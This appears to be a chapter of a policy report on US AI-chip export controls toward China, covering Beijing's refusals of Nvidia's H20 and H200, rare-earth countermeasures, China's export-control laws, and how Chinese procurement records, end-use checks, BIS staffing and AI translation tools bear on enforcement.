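On 15 July 2025, as Washington prepared to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). According to Quartz, Lutnick thought China was "more than capable" of building its own chips, so the United States should stay one step ahead of what China could build, and then Chinese companies would keep buying American ones. David Sacks of the White House said the same day that the United States needed to take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

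Opponents of the sales also assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy the chips and would do so. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected three days later that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei could produce. On 25 August the committee proposed selling only chips slightly better than the best that China could make in quantity, while holding China's total computing power to a tenth of America's. It said this would "extend Chinese dependence" on American hardware. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* set out the arguments on each side, from keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software to the danger of military use, and all of these rest on the same assumption.

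On 31 July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the agency invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It also cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and American experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia told the Associated Press its chips had no backdoors.

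Chinese officials then told companies to avoid the H20. OODA Loop, a technology news site, summarises a Financial Times report that some senior leaders had found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". The word "addicted" recalls the opium trade, which Britain fought two nineteenth-century wars to protect and which Chinese schoolbooks treat as the start of a century of humiliation. Nvidia stopped production, and The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that about 700,000 chips intended for China were idle. In November Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said H20 sales in the latest quarter were about $50 million. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter when Washington banned the chip.

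Someone who knew Chinese history would have told Lutnick to choose another word, but better wording would probably not have saved the sales. In September the Cyberspace Administration pushed ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for a different Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D, which nobody had called addictive, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*. Lutnick's remark may have hastened the refusal or hardened its tone, but Beijing's policy extended beyond the product he was discussing.

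Knowledge of Chinese institutions was more useful, and newspapers had reported much of it. In May 2023, after a security review, China's Cyberspace Administration barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that new energy-efficiency rules from the National Development and Reform Commission could keep the chip out of new data centres.

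The outcome was not obvious from these reports. Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s after the 2024 guidance, so an official in July 2025 had some reason to think that Beijing would again complain and let the purchases go ahead. But Washington's ban in April had made a Chinese refusal more likely by showing buyers how suddenly the supply could stop. A careful forecaster might have given a refusal a probability of a third or a half. Lutnick's argument that a slightly better chip would keep the customer did not account for that possibility.

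### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that BIS presented the rule as closing a loophole for "legally distinct" subsidiaries. American compliance lawyers already knew its 50 per cent ownership test, which BIS copied from the Treasury office that runs financial sanctions, according to The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026). Under the test, a firm is restricted if, for example, one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 20 per cent. In Washington the rule could look like a routine change, but for Chinese companies it meant that many firms not on any list would lose access to American goods at once.

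China's Commerce Ministry responded on 9 October by widening the controls it had placed on some rare earths in April and adding certain industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, which chipmaking machines, cars and missiles all need. Under the new rules, according to a study for the Dutch government by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, a company in a third country would need a Chinese licence to sell a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese mining, processing or magnet technology. The ministry also refused all exports for foreign military use, promised closer scrutiny of sales for advanced chip production, and copied the American 50 per cent test.

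President Trump wrote the next day that the move was "a real surprise". It should have been less surprising, because the Commerce Ministry had already answered several American or allied measures with mineral controls, usually within days.

| American or allied step | Chinese step on minerals | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first AI chip rules | None for nine months | – |
| 30 June 2023: Dutch limits on chipmaking tools | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | 3 |
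| 17 October 2023: wider chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for some graphite | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: memory controls and 140 listings | 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most countries | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
| 29 September 2025: affiliates rule | 9 October 2025: wider rare-earth controls | 10 |

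Anyone who followed the ministry's notices could have written the first five rows before BIS published its rule. Those rows would not have been enough to predict the size of the response, because the earlier controls mostly restricted exports from China itself, while the October rules also covered goods made elsewhere. Yet Qiao-Franco and colleagues note that a regulation of October 2024 had already authorised the ministry to punish foreign firms that passed on products with controlled Chinese content. A specialist in Chinese trade law would have known about this power, but not when the ministry would use it.

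In May and June 2025 Beijing held back rare-earth shipments until Washington made concessions, including lifting its new limits on chip-design software. In July Derek Scissors, who studies the Chinese economy at the American Enterprise Institute, said he thought Chinese leverage had ended America's ability to do anything meaningful on export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese May Have Gained Export Control Leverage Over US, Expert Says* reports that David Feith, a former State Department official, disagreed. Feith thought Washington had more leverage because so many goods that China needed were still uncontrolled, but he worried that American officials would feel "cowed".

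Events that autumn supported Scissors's prediction, as BIS suspended the affiliates rule in exchange for a pause in Beijing's October rare-earth controls. But his prediction was too sweeping. In November 2026, while the pause was still in effect, BIS issued the remote-access rule, its widest chip restriction since the truce. Feith was right that Washington could escalate again. Neither man predicted that each government would create a control and then use it mainly by suspending it in exchange for concessions.

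### How China built its own controls

Beijing could respond quickly because it had spent about five years assembling the means to do so. For most of the previous seventy years, it had been a target of export controls. Qiao-Franco and colleagues trace that experience to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the communist bloc from 1949. During the Korean War, its members also refused to sell China hundreds of items that they would sell to the Soviet Union. Washington relaxed the limits in the 1970s and 1980s, when it wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow, but kept some of them after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. China later joined the group that governs nuclear exports, but the members of three similar groups kept it out. Beijing took its exclusion as a sign that export controls were a weapon aimed at it.

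China's own export controls were narrow at first. From the mid-1990s they covered weapons and the chemicals, germs and nuclear materials for making them. The famous exception is the reported halt in rare-earth shipments to Japan during a 2010 dispute over islands, though historians still argue about whether it took place.

China's modern export-control system began as a response to the first Trump administration's measures against ZTE, Huawei and TikTok. In August 2020 Chinese ministries updated their catalogue of restricted technologies for the first time in 12 years, adding 23 categories, including some AI. The update let Beijing veto any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which Washington was then demanding. Under the September 2025 settlement, ByteDance kept the algorithm and charged the new American-controlled company for using it.

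The Export Control Law followed at the end of 2020. It leaves "national security" undefined, makes exporters judge whether an unlisted item might need a licence, and applies to people outside China. A regulation that took effect in December 2024 merged the lists of dual-use goods into one catalogue of about 700 entries under the Commerce Ministry. In January 2025 the ministry put the first 28 companies on its equivalent of the Entity List. All were American defence contractors with little or no business in China, so the listings caused almost no economic harm and look like a trial run. In April it added the seven rare earths to the catalogue.

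By that autumn, the ministry could impose a new control just by issuing a notice. The law, the catalogue and the licensing office were in place, and because China dominates the processing of rare earths, the ministry didn't need to persuade allies, as Washington had needed to persuade the Netherlands and Japan. The October notices came on the first working day after an eight-day national holiday. Chinese officials could hardly have drafted such far-reaching rules in the time the holiday left them, so they had probably prepared most of them earlier and waited for an occasion.

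If so, BIS gave the ministry a reason to use the rare-earth controls at a moment of its choosing, and a 50 per cent test to copy, but did not cause the controls simply by offending Beijing. Qiao-Franco and colleagues call this pattern a "relational logic", in which China calibrates its controls to what other governments do, and add that China's new mechanisms often take years to mature. Their account explains why the ministry was ready, and an official could use it for the next forecast, but because they wrote it after October 2025, it is not evidence that specialists predicted these controls.

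They also find an industrial motive for the rare-earth controls, which keep raw materials at home, where Chinese companies can turn them into magnets, batteries and cars that earn more abroad. This motive is a reason to expect Beijing to keep some of the controls even if Washington apologised, whereas an analyst who saw only retaliation might expect Beijing to give them up.

### The H200 and its missing buyers

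In December 2025, after the H20 had failed, the Trump administration offered China the H200, a chip about six times as powerful. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials seemed to have concluded that H200 sales could slow China's drive for its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in January that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia told Chinese customers it hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February 2026 and would then add production.

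According to the same reports, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many chips they wanted and for what. The reports also said officials were discussing import limits and a rule requiring companies to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips with each order of H200s.

Beijing's signals kept changing over the next year. In January 2026 China reportedly agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s. In April Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought any, as Lohn noted in testimony that month. By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, and Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that none had arrived because the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July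 Chinese officials told some of the companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should give Chinese chips priority for running models.

The American conditions may have contributed to the refusal. To collect its 25 per cent, Washington required the chips to pass through the United States, where a laboratory also tested them. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says that Chinese officials worried that the detour would let someone plant hidden vulnerabilities. The Cyberspace Administration had publicly objected to the H20 over backdoors only months earlier, so the policy's designers had reason to expect this worry. One of Khaleej Times' sources attributed the pullback partly to changes on the American side but could not say which changes mattered.

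CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import* reports that by November 2026 several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while most of the chips were still held in Hong Kong. It also reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, around $37,500 per chip including its share of the server, the $2.4 billion that Chinese customers spent on licensed Nvidia chips in the quarter to late October would buy about 64,000 chips. The true number could be higher, since Nvidia sells chips for less than the price of a finished server, but it is probably close to a tenth of the 750,000 that Washington had cleared.

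The H20 episode was the best guide to Beijing's reactions, and using it required no knowledge of Chinese. The press reports of December 2025 were also close, since they already described rationing that favored domestic chips. McGuire interpreted the H20 refusal as a tactic for getting better chips, which was less accurate because Beijing kept restricting purchases after it got them. A prediction that China would buy nothing would have been correct in April but not by October.

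Beijing's rationing by purpose suggests a rule that could help with the next forecast. Beijing seems to let in American chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and to protect the market where Chinese chips are nearly good enough. Some orders may already not fit this rule. The Indian Express article *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported in October 2026 that the three companies had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, mainly for running models. The card performs about as well as the one that the Cyberspace Administration had made companies cancel a year earlier. Either Beijing has relaxed its restrictions because computing power is so short, or the companies are ordering before they know whether they may take delivery.

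### Chipmaking tools, where the expectation held

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later BIS restricted the machines that make them. On the day of Sullivan's speech two China analysts at Carnegie China, Sam Bresnick and Nathaniel Sher, published a forecast in ChinaFile, *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022). SMIC had just made 7-nanometre chips on tools meant for the older 14-nanometre generation. Bresnick and Sher argued that limits on older tools would hurt American suppliers and might not do much to weaken Chinese firms' ability to innovate.

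The officials have the better record so far on advanced chips. Four years later, SMIC has not moved past 7 nanometres, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Prices on the unofficial market are independent evidence that supports this. Chinese companies would not pay triple for an H200 server, or order $35 billion of workstation cards, if Huawei could meet their needs. Nvidia has told partners that it may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders for those cards.

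Bresnick and Sher's forecast was more accurate about chipmaking tools, where Chinese makers have been gaining on foreign competitors. But the forecast is hard to assess because its main claims use the word "may", and "ability to innovate" could refer to the toolmakers or to SMIC.

Officials correctly predicted the direction of Beijing's reactions but misjudged their scale. After Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip in 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. The department's June 2025 forecast of that year's Chinese AI chip output also proved far too low. Both statements understated China's capacity, which made the department's controls look effective.

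The broad prediction held despite these errors because Huawei, SMIC, the planners and the cities all wanted as many advanced chips as possible, and the shortage of machines limited them whatever they decided. The forecasts for the H20 and the H200 failed because they had to predict what ministries would allow as well as what Chinese companies wanted. The answer to the first disagreement therefore depends on the rule. Engineers can predict much of what a tool control denies, but the effect of a sale, or of a rule that Beijing can answer with a control of its own, depends on Chinese officials.

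### Reasons to discount the record

None of the American officials gave a probability or a date, so nobody can score their predictions as Tetlock scored those of his experts. Lutnick could claim to have been partly right, because Chinese developers do want Nvidia's products, as the $35 billion of orders shows. But he misjudged the Chinese government, which rations those products because it fears the dependence he described.

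Some of the statements may not have been forecasts. Lutnick also said in July 2025 that the H20 was part of a trade deal involving rare-earth magnets, and an official defending a concession has a motive to present it as good strategy. His audience may have taken him at his word. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November 2026 that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back Chinese industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). If the people who made that argument did not believe it, they had no mistaken belief for a China specialist to correct.

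Chinese refusals are just as hard to interpret. Beijing may have wanted the chips all along and held out for better terms. If it was holding out for something like the H200, it should have stopped refusing when Washington offered that chip, but for the most part it did not. Supporters of this bargaining theory can reply that Beijing is now waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The theory can be tested only if they specify, before Washington makes an offer, which chip would satisfy Beijing.

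Hindsight also makes the warnings look better than they were. The table of mineral controls seems to show a reliable pattern when it includes the October 2025 row, but an analyst who had drawn one up in mid-2023 would have had only one fast response and nine months of silence to go on. Reporters and specialists also issue many warnings that don't come true. Bloomberg's 2024 report is remembered because of what happened to the H20 a year later, and few people would cite it if sales had recovered.

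There are also very few cases. Officials who were right half the time would still be wrong in at least three cases out of four about 31 per cent of the time (5 chances in 16). The H20 and the H200 are close to being one case, since the same people made the same assumption about the same buyers within six months. All four cases are famous, the first three because Beijing reacted dramatically. BIS has added many Chinese firms to the Entity List without provoking a response that made headlines, and any correct predictions of silence on those occasions are not counted here.

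A failed prediction does not always mean a failed policy. The House committee that opposed sales of the H20 wanted Chinese companies to go without it, and Beijing's own limits had that effect. They also kept Chinese companies from getting the H200s in Hong Kong. Each H200 has the processing power of an H100, so the 600,000 in storage amount to about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch estimates Huawei will produce this year. Beijing's limits raised D, the computing power that Chinese firms do without, without weakening American controls. They also raised R by reserving customers for Huawei. Whether the refusal helped or hurt the United States depends on which effect lasts longer. An official who had foreseen it could have offered the chips anyway as a minor concession in the trade talks, at some risk that Beijing would change its mind and take them.

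Forecasts made before the event avoid hindsight bias, and several date from November 2026. The day after Washington announced the remote-access rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Judging by the table, Beijing should have imposed a minerals control within days, but Xi instead warmly welcomed Trump in Shenzhen that week. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing would do better to negotiate with the friendlier parts of the administration and hold off on rare earths, since reimposing those controls would destroy the truce. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the scandal over Nvidia's chips reaching China could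 still cause a major escalation. The pauses on the affiliates rule and the October rare-earth controls both end on 10 January 2027.

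## Language and institutional knowledge in enforcement

Investigators can sometimes find out which company recently sold chips to a Chinese university by reading procurement notices, which many Chinese public institutions publish. The notices are in Chinese, and the sellers they name are often not on any American list.

Both sides of the argument over area expertise have reason to want this enforcement work done. People who trust technical chokepoints need someone to notice when restricted chips reach China anyway, and a ban on sales to named buyers covers only the buyers that BIS can identify. The two sides disagree about how much of the work requires someone who reads Chinese, and whether better-designed rules could reduce it.

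### From a purchase notice to a listing

An investigation often starts with a tender, in which a buyer describes what it wants, or an award, which names the winning supplier and the price. Neither document proves that the goods arrived. Some notices give a model name, but others list only specifications, from which the investigator has to work out what the goods are.

The next step is to check the company register. Every company in China has an 18-character registration code and a legal representative, the individual with authority to sign for it, and most have shareholders on public record. Tracing ownership up through the shareholders can lead to a parent company that the supplier's name does not suggest. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, traces a supplier to a state-linked parent in this way in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*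 (2026).

Small differences in a shareholder filing can change a company's legal status. Under the Affiliates Rule's 50 per cent test, if a listed company owns half of firm A and A owns half of firm B, both are restricted, although the listed company's indirect share of B is only a quarter. If the listed company owns 49 per cent of A and no other listed firm holds a stake, neither A nor B is restricted. BIS has suspended that rule, but a separate ownership test applies to AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) quotes BIS guidance from May 2026 that a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even when the buyer is elsewhere.

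Names cause problems throughout enforcement. The Entity List mostly gives them in Latin letters, with aliases and an address. One of its oldest Chinese entries is Northwestern Polytechnical University, whose Chinese name means "Northwest Industrial University", so a word-for-word translation would not match the listed name. Many companies have names beginning with *Zhongke*, an abbreviation associated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but only some belong to the academy, and others have no connection to it. A reader who recognises the abbreviation still needs to check the company register for a link.

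BIS could reduce this difficulty by including Chinese names and registration codes in the Entity List, as the US Treasury often does in its sanctions list. Exporters' software could then match many listed companies exactly. Someone who knew the Chinese registration system would have to propose the change, but exporters would then need less of that knowledge.

The last step is to propose a listing. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides by majority vote. It needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe the company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests. A translated award notice is not enough if the committee cannot tell whether the supplier named in it is the company proposed for listing.

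### What procurement records show

The best-known study of this kind, CSET's *Silicon Twist*, searched 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips. Nearly all the chips were American designs, from Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and the study found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. The military bought the chips through seven intermediaries, none of which were on an American list of restricted buyers. Probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence at the time.

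CSET concluded that chasing suppliers one by one would be like playing "whack-a-mole" and recommended controls based on the technical features of chips, regardless of the buyer. BIS introduced controls of that kind a few months later, in October 2022. Researchers who read Chinese thus produced some of the best evidence for a rule that depends less on knowing Chinese buyers. They also urged the government to collect and analyse more Chinese-language sources. CSET was unsure whether the United States should try to manage the Chinese military's access to chips at all, given the harm to its own industry and alliances.

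Since October 2022, a restricted chip in a notice from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has been a sign that chips may be getting past U.S. export controls. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examines more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025 and reports that more than 540 name a specific chip. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800, and that the records do not show whether restricted chips reached the military. Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026) concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access. WireScreen sells data on Chinese firms, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such records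 are valuable, but other groups have found similar requests.

One of those groups is the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, used tenders to show the military adopting Chinese AI models. Reuters (2025) reported that this work covered several hundred tenders from six months, but could not verify all of them. Jamestown's 2026 study turned to universities and other institutions that wanted chips. According to Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200*, an account on a small technology site, the study examined documents from at least seven institutions, most of them dated October to December 2025. Several asked for "domestic" chips with 141 gigabytes of memory, which matches Nvidia's H200 but no Chinese chip then on sale.

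Live in the Future takes the documents as proof that China depends on American chips. Cheung is more favourable to the controls, concluding in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds* that they imposed "meaningful constraints until January 2026", when Washington opened H200 sales. Both readings fit the same tenders. A university that requests a restricted chip may expect to receive it, or may be short of computing power because the controls are working.

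For *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Sam Bresnick reviewed thousands of Chinese military notices and found hundreds that asked for advanced American hardware, including a laboratory's May 2025 request for sixteen Nvidia H100s. They say they could not judge the scale of the military's use from these documents. Bresnick doubted the controls on older chipmaking tools in 2022, but he now argues that selling computing power to Chinese companies helps the military, which buys AI models trained on those companies' American chips. That argument depends on knowing what the military orders from civilian firms.

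Such studies document very few chips. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. With their servers and cooling, 56 chips would draw roughly 80 kilowatts, about a 20,000th of the power that *No Red Flags* estimated for all the restricted chips in China. C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and secret purchases never appear in public notices. Procurement records are therefore a poor measure of how many chips reach China, but they are more useful for identifying buyers and sellers.

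Identifying military suppliers from contract notices takes a great deal of labour. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winners, and looked up only the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Eleven of the fifteen biggest winners were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 reported no state ownership, so an official who searched only for state companies would have missed most of them.

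Knowing who the buyer is does not always help enforcement. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* reports that Northwestern Polytechnical bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, about $123,000. BIS has had the university on its Entity List since 2001. The university posted a purchase record on its own website that named the seller, a local company for which Reuters could not find contact details.

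Exporters could do some of this reading themselves. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's public directory of more than 120 partners in China with WireScreen's database of procurement records. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that Washington had listed for military ties. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Some tenders asked for Nvidia products, but the records did not show that every deal included them, and Nvidia replied that partners do not necessarily receive anything from it. A compliance officer who read Chinese could have made the same comparison. Ryan Fedasiuk, who co-wrote *Silicon Twist* and later advised the State Department on technology, told the magazine that Nvidia should be doing more to check.

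### End-use checks and the Commerce Ministry

An end-use check is an inspection by the exporting government to confirm who holds a controlled item and what it is used for. Under a 2004 understanding, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must ask China's Commerce Ministry to arrange any check in China. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former U.S. Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" checks when she was in government and sometimes allowed only half a day.

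Before October 2022, a company could remain unchecked for a long time without much consequence. BIS might put it on the Unverified List, its list of foreign organisations whose reliability it could not confirm, which meant more paperwork for exporters. On 7 October 2022, BIS set two deadlines. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that a company now goes on the Unverified List if no check takes place within 60 days of the request. If the host government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which is far more damaging.

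The policy punishes companies for what their government does. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) quotes the rule, which gives "a sustained lack of cooperation by a host government authority" as a possible ground for listing. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reports that YMTC was among the companies BIS added. The second deadline for these companies was 6 December.

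The policy suited the institution it was meant to influence, whether or not its drafters had this in mind. The Commerce Ministry controlled the inspectors' access and is also responsible for keeping foreign trade open for Chinese companies. A company at risk of being put on the Entity List had strong reason to press the ministry to let the inspectors in. The same threat would probably have less effect on a security regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration. An analyst who thought of China as a single actor guarding its sovereignty might have expected a refusal. In November 2022, Export Compliance Daily reported a forecast that more and more companies would move from the Unverified List to the Entity List.

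BIS reported early improvement in its checks on Chinese companies. In December 2022 its head, Alan Estevez, described a recent "change in attitude" at China's commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Later that month BIS verified 27 organisations and took them off the Unverified List, as the law firm Wiley reported in *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. BIS also moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Moscow had not allowed checks. Russia was at war and already under heavy sanctions, so its government had little American trade left to protect by cooperating.

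Other events may explain part of the change. Xi Jinping met President Biden in November 2022, when both governments wanted calmer relations, and China was about to drop the Covid-19 restrictions that had made visits difficult. Estevez was also judging his own policy. In August 2023, days before Commerce Secretary Raimondo travelled to Beijing, BIS removed more than two dozen Chinese names from the Unverified List, which suggests that removals had also become useful as a diplomatic gesture.

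BIS put YMTC on the Entity List that December despite the cooperation, citing the risk that it would supply Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, both already listed. The ministry may have concluded that letting inspectors in protects ordinary companies but not the ones Washington most wants to stop. If so, the policy will be least effective with the companies most important to chip controls.

Checks on AI chips became more important when Washington began licensing the H200. When BIS refused nearly all sales of the best chips to China, inspectors had few lawful ones to visit. Chinese customers now hold thousands of licensed chips, and the licences rely mainly on exporters' certifications and buyers' own screening. BIS cannot check for itself where those chips are without the consent of the Chinese ministry that is negotiating the trade truce with Washington.

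### Who does the reading at BIS

BIS is small for the amount of trade it oversees. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024. Much of the recent funding went to controls on Russia and to an office that protects American communications networks. BIS's budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025. CNAS (2025) estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded what BIS spent on enforcement in a year.

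The Trump administration has asked Congress for a much larger bureau. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the figures for the whole bureau, and *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), the BIS head's July testimony to Congress, gives those for enforcement.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
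| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler did not say how many of the 299 read Chinese, and BIS does not appear to publish a figure. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* breaks down the new posts as 290 enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 specialised engineers. Some of the 57 may read Chinese, but the request singles out engineering as the expertise BIS lacks. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and reassessed its staffing needs for each annual budget, so it is hard to know whether anyone has estimated how many linguists it needs.

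BIS can use intelligence agencies, commercial databases and outside research, so its staff count understates the expertise it can draw on. C4ADS, for example, published an analysis of Megaspeed's ownership two months before BIS listed the company, although the analysis may not have prompted the listing. Many of the public findings about Chinese buyers have come from nonprofits, journalists and data companies. BIS cannot direct their research, which may stop when a grant ends or interest in a story fades.

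The administration's argument for the money also favours other kinds of work. In April, Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported the Commerce Secretary arguing that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Total BIS penalties did rise from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the settlements Kessler listed were with Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, large Western companies that American investigators can compel to hand over records. Identifying a small supplier in Xi'an may lead to a listing but is unlikely to lead to a fine, so a bureau that measured itself by revenue would have little reason to hire people to do it.

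### Machine translation and AI agents

Machine translation weakens the case for hiring large numbers of linguists. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for an investigation with *The New York Times*. At five minutes each, one person would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work. Language models can translate and sort that many documents in a small fraction of the time, and AI agents can then look up suppliers in registers and draft a file on each. McFaul and Bresnick cite a Chinese military unit that sought similar help in August 2025, asking for a system based on DeepSeek to do "multilingual translation, key information extraction" and other analysis.

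The rarity of relevant documents limits how far BIS could rely on such a system alone. *Silicon Twist* found 24 relevant contracts in 66,000 records, or one in 2,750. A model that caught all 24 and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 684 alerts, of which 660 (96 per cent) would be false. That would still reduce the number of documents people had to check from 66,000 to 684. But someone would have to check them, because a false alert that led to a listing could cut an innocent company off from its suppliers.

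Company names are a likely source of screening errors. Shaanxi and Shanxi are neighbouring provinces whose names differ in Mandarin only by tone, and the extra "a" distinguishes them in Latin letters. Thousands of companies have one or the other in their names. Screening software that tolerates small spelling differences to catch typing mistakes could confuse a firm in one province with a firm in the other. Matching Chinese characters avoids this mistake, and matching registration codes avoids nearly all mistakes of this kind. The risk is greatest where an American document gives the name only in Latin letters.

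The "domestic" chips in the Jamestown study illustrate an error that accurate translation cannot prevent. Any competent system, or a human translator who knew nothing about chips, would translate the Chinese word correctly. An engineer, or a model with access to chip data sheets, could spot the clue in the 141 gigabytes of memory. Someone familiar with Chinese procurement could explain why a buyer might use the label, since Beijing has been pressing institutions to buy Chinese. The label could also be partly true if it referred to a server that a Chinese company had built around American chips. Costello found that procurement records frequently disguised American chips inside "domestic" servers. Live in the Future's account of the tenders is somewhat confused, because it lists Jilin University both among the buyers that asked for "domestic" chips and among those that named the H200 openly.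 The original notices would settle that point, but they would not show what the university received.

There seems to be no published test that compares AI agents with investigators who read Chinese on this kind of work. Testers could build one from past cases by giving both groups the records that existed before BIS listed a set of companies, mixing in similar companies that had done nothing wrong, and counting the suppliers each group missed and the innocent firms it accused. Until someone does this, the claim that AI has replaced linguists in enforcement rests on AI's general language ability. AI now translates notices very well, but that is weaker evidence that an agent can reliably follow an ownership chain through incomplete records.

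Linguists and AI models cannot read information that the records leave out. The Wire China found that official data concealed the names of some military suppliers' customers, which generally indicates a sensitive state buyer. WireScreen says it can find some companies absent from procurement filings by linking owners, managers and shared identifiers, but that method needs access to company records, and in 2023 some Chinese data providers cut off foreign customers from corporate registration data. Studies that embarrass a university or a military unit also give it a reason to publish less, so wider use of AI to read these records could lead to fewer being published.

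## Whether missing knowledge or politics decides the rules

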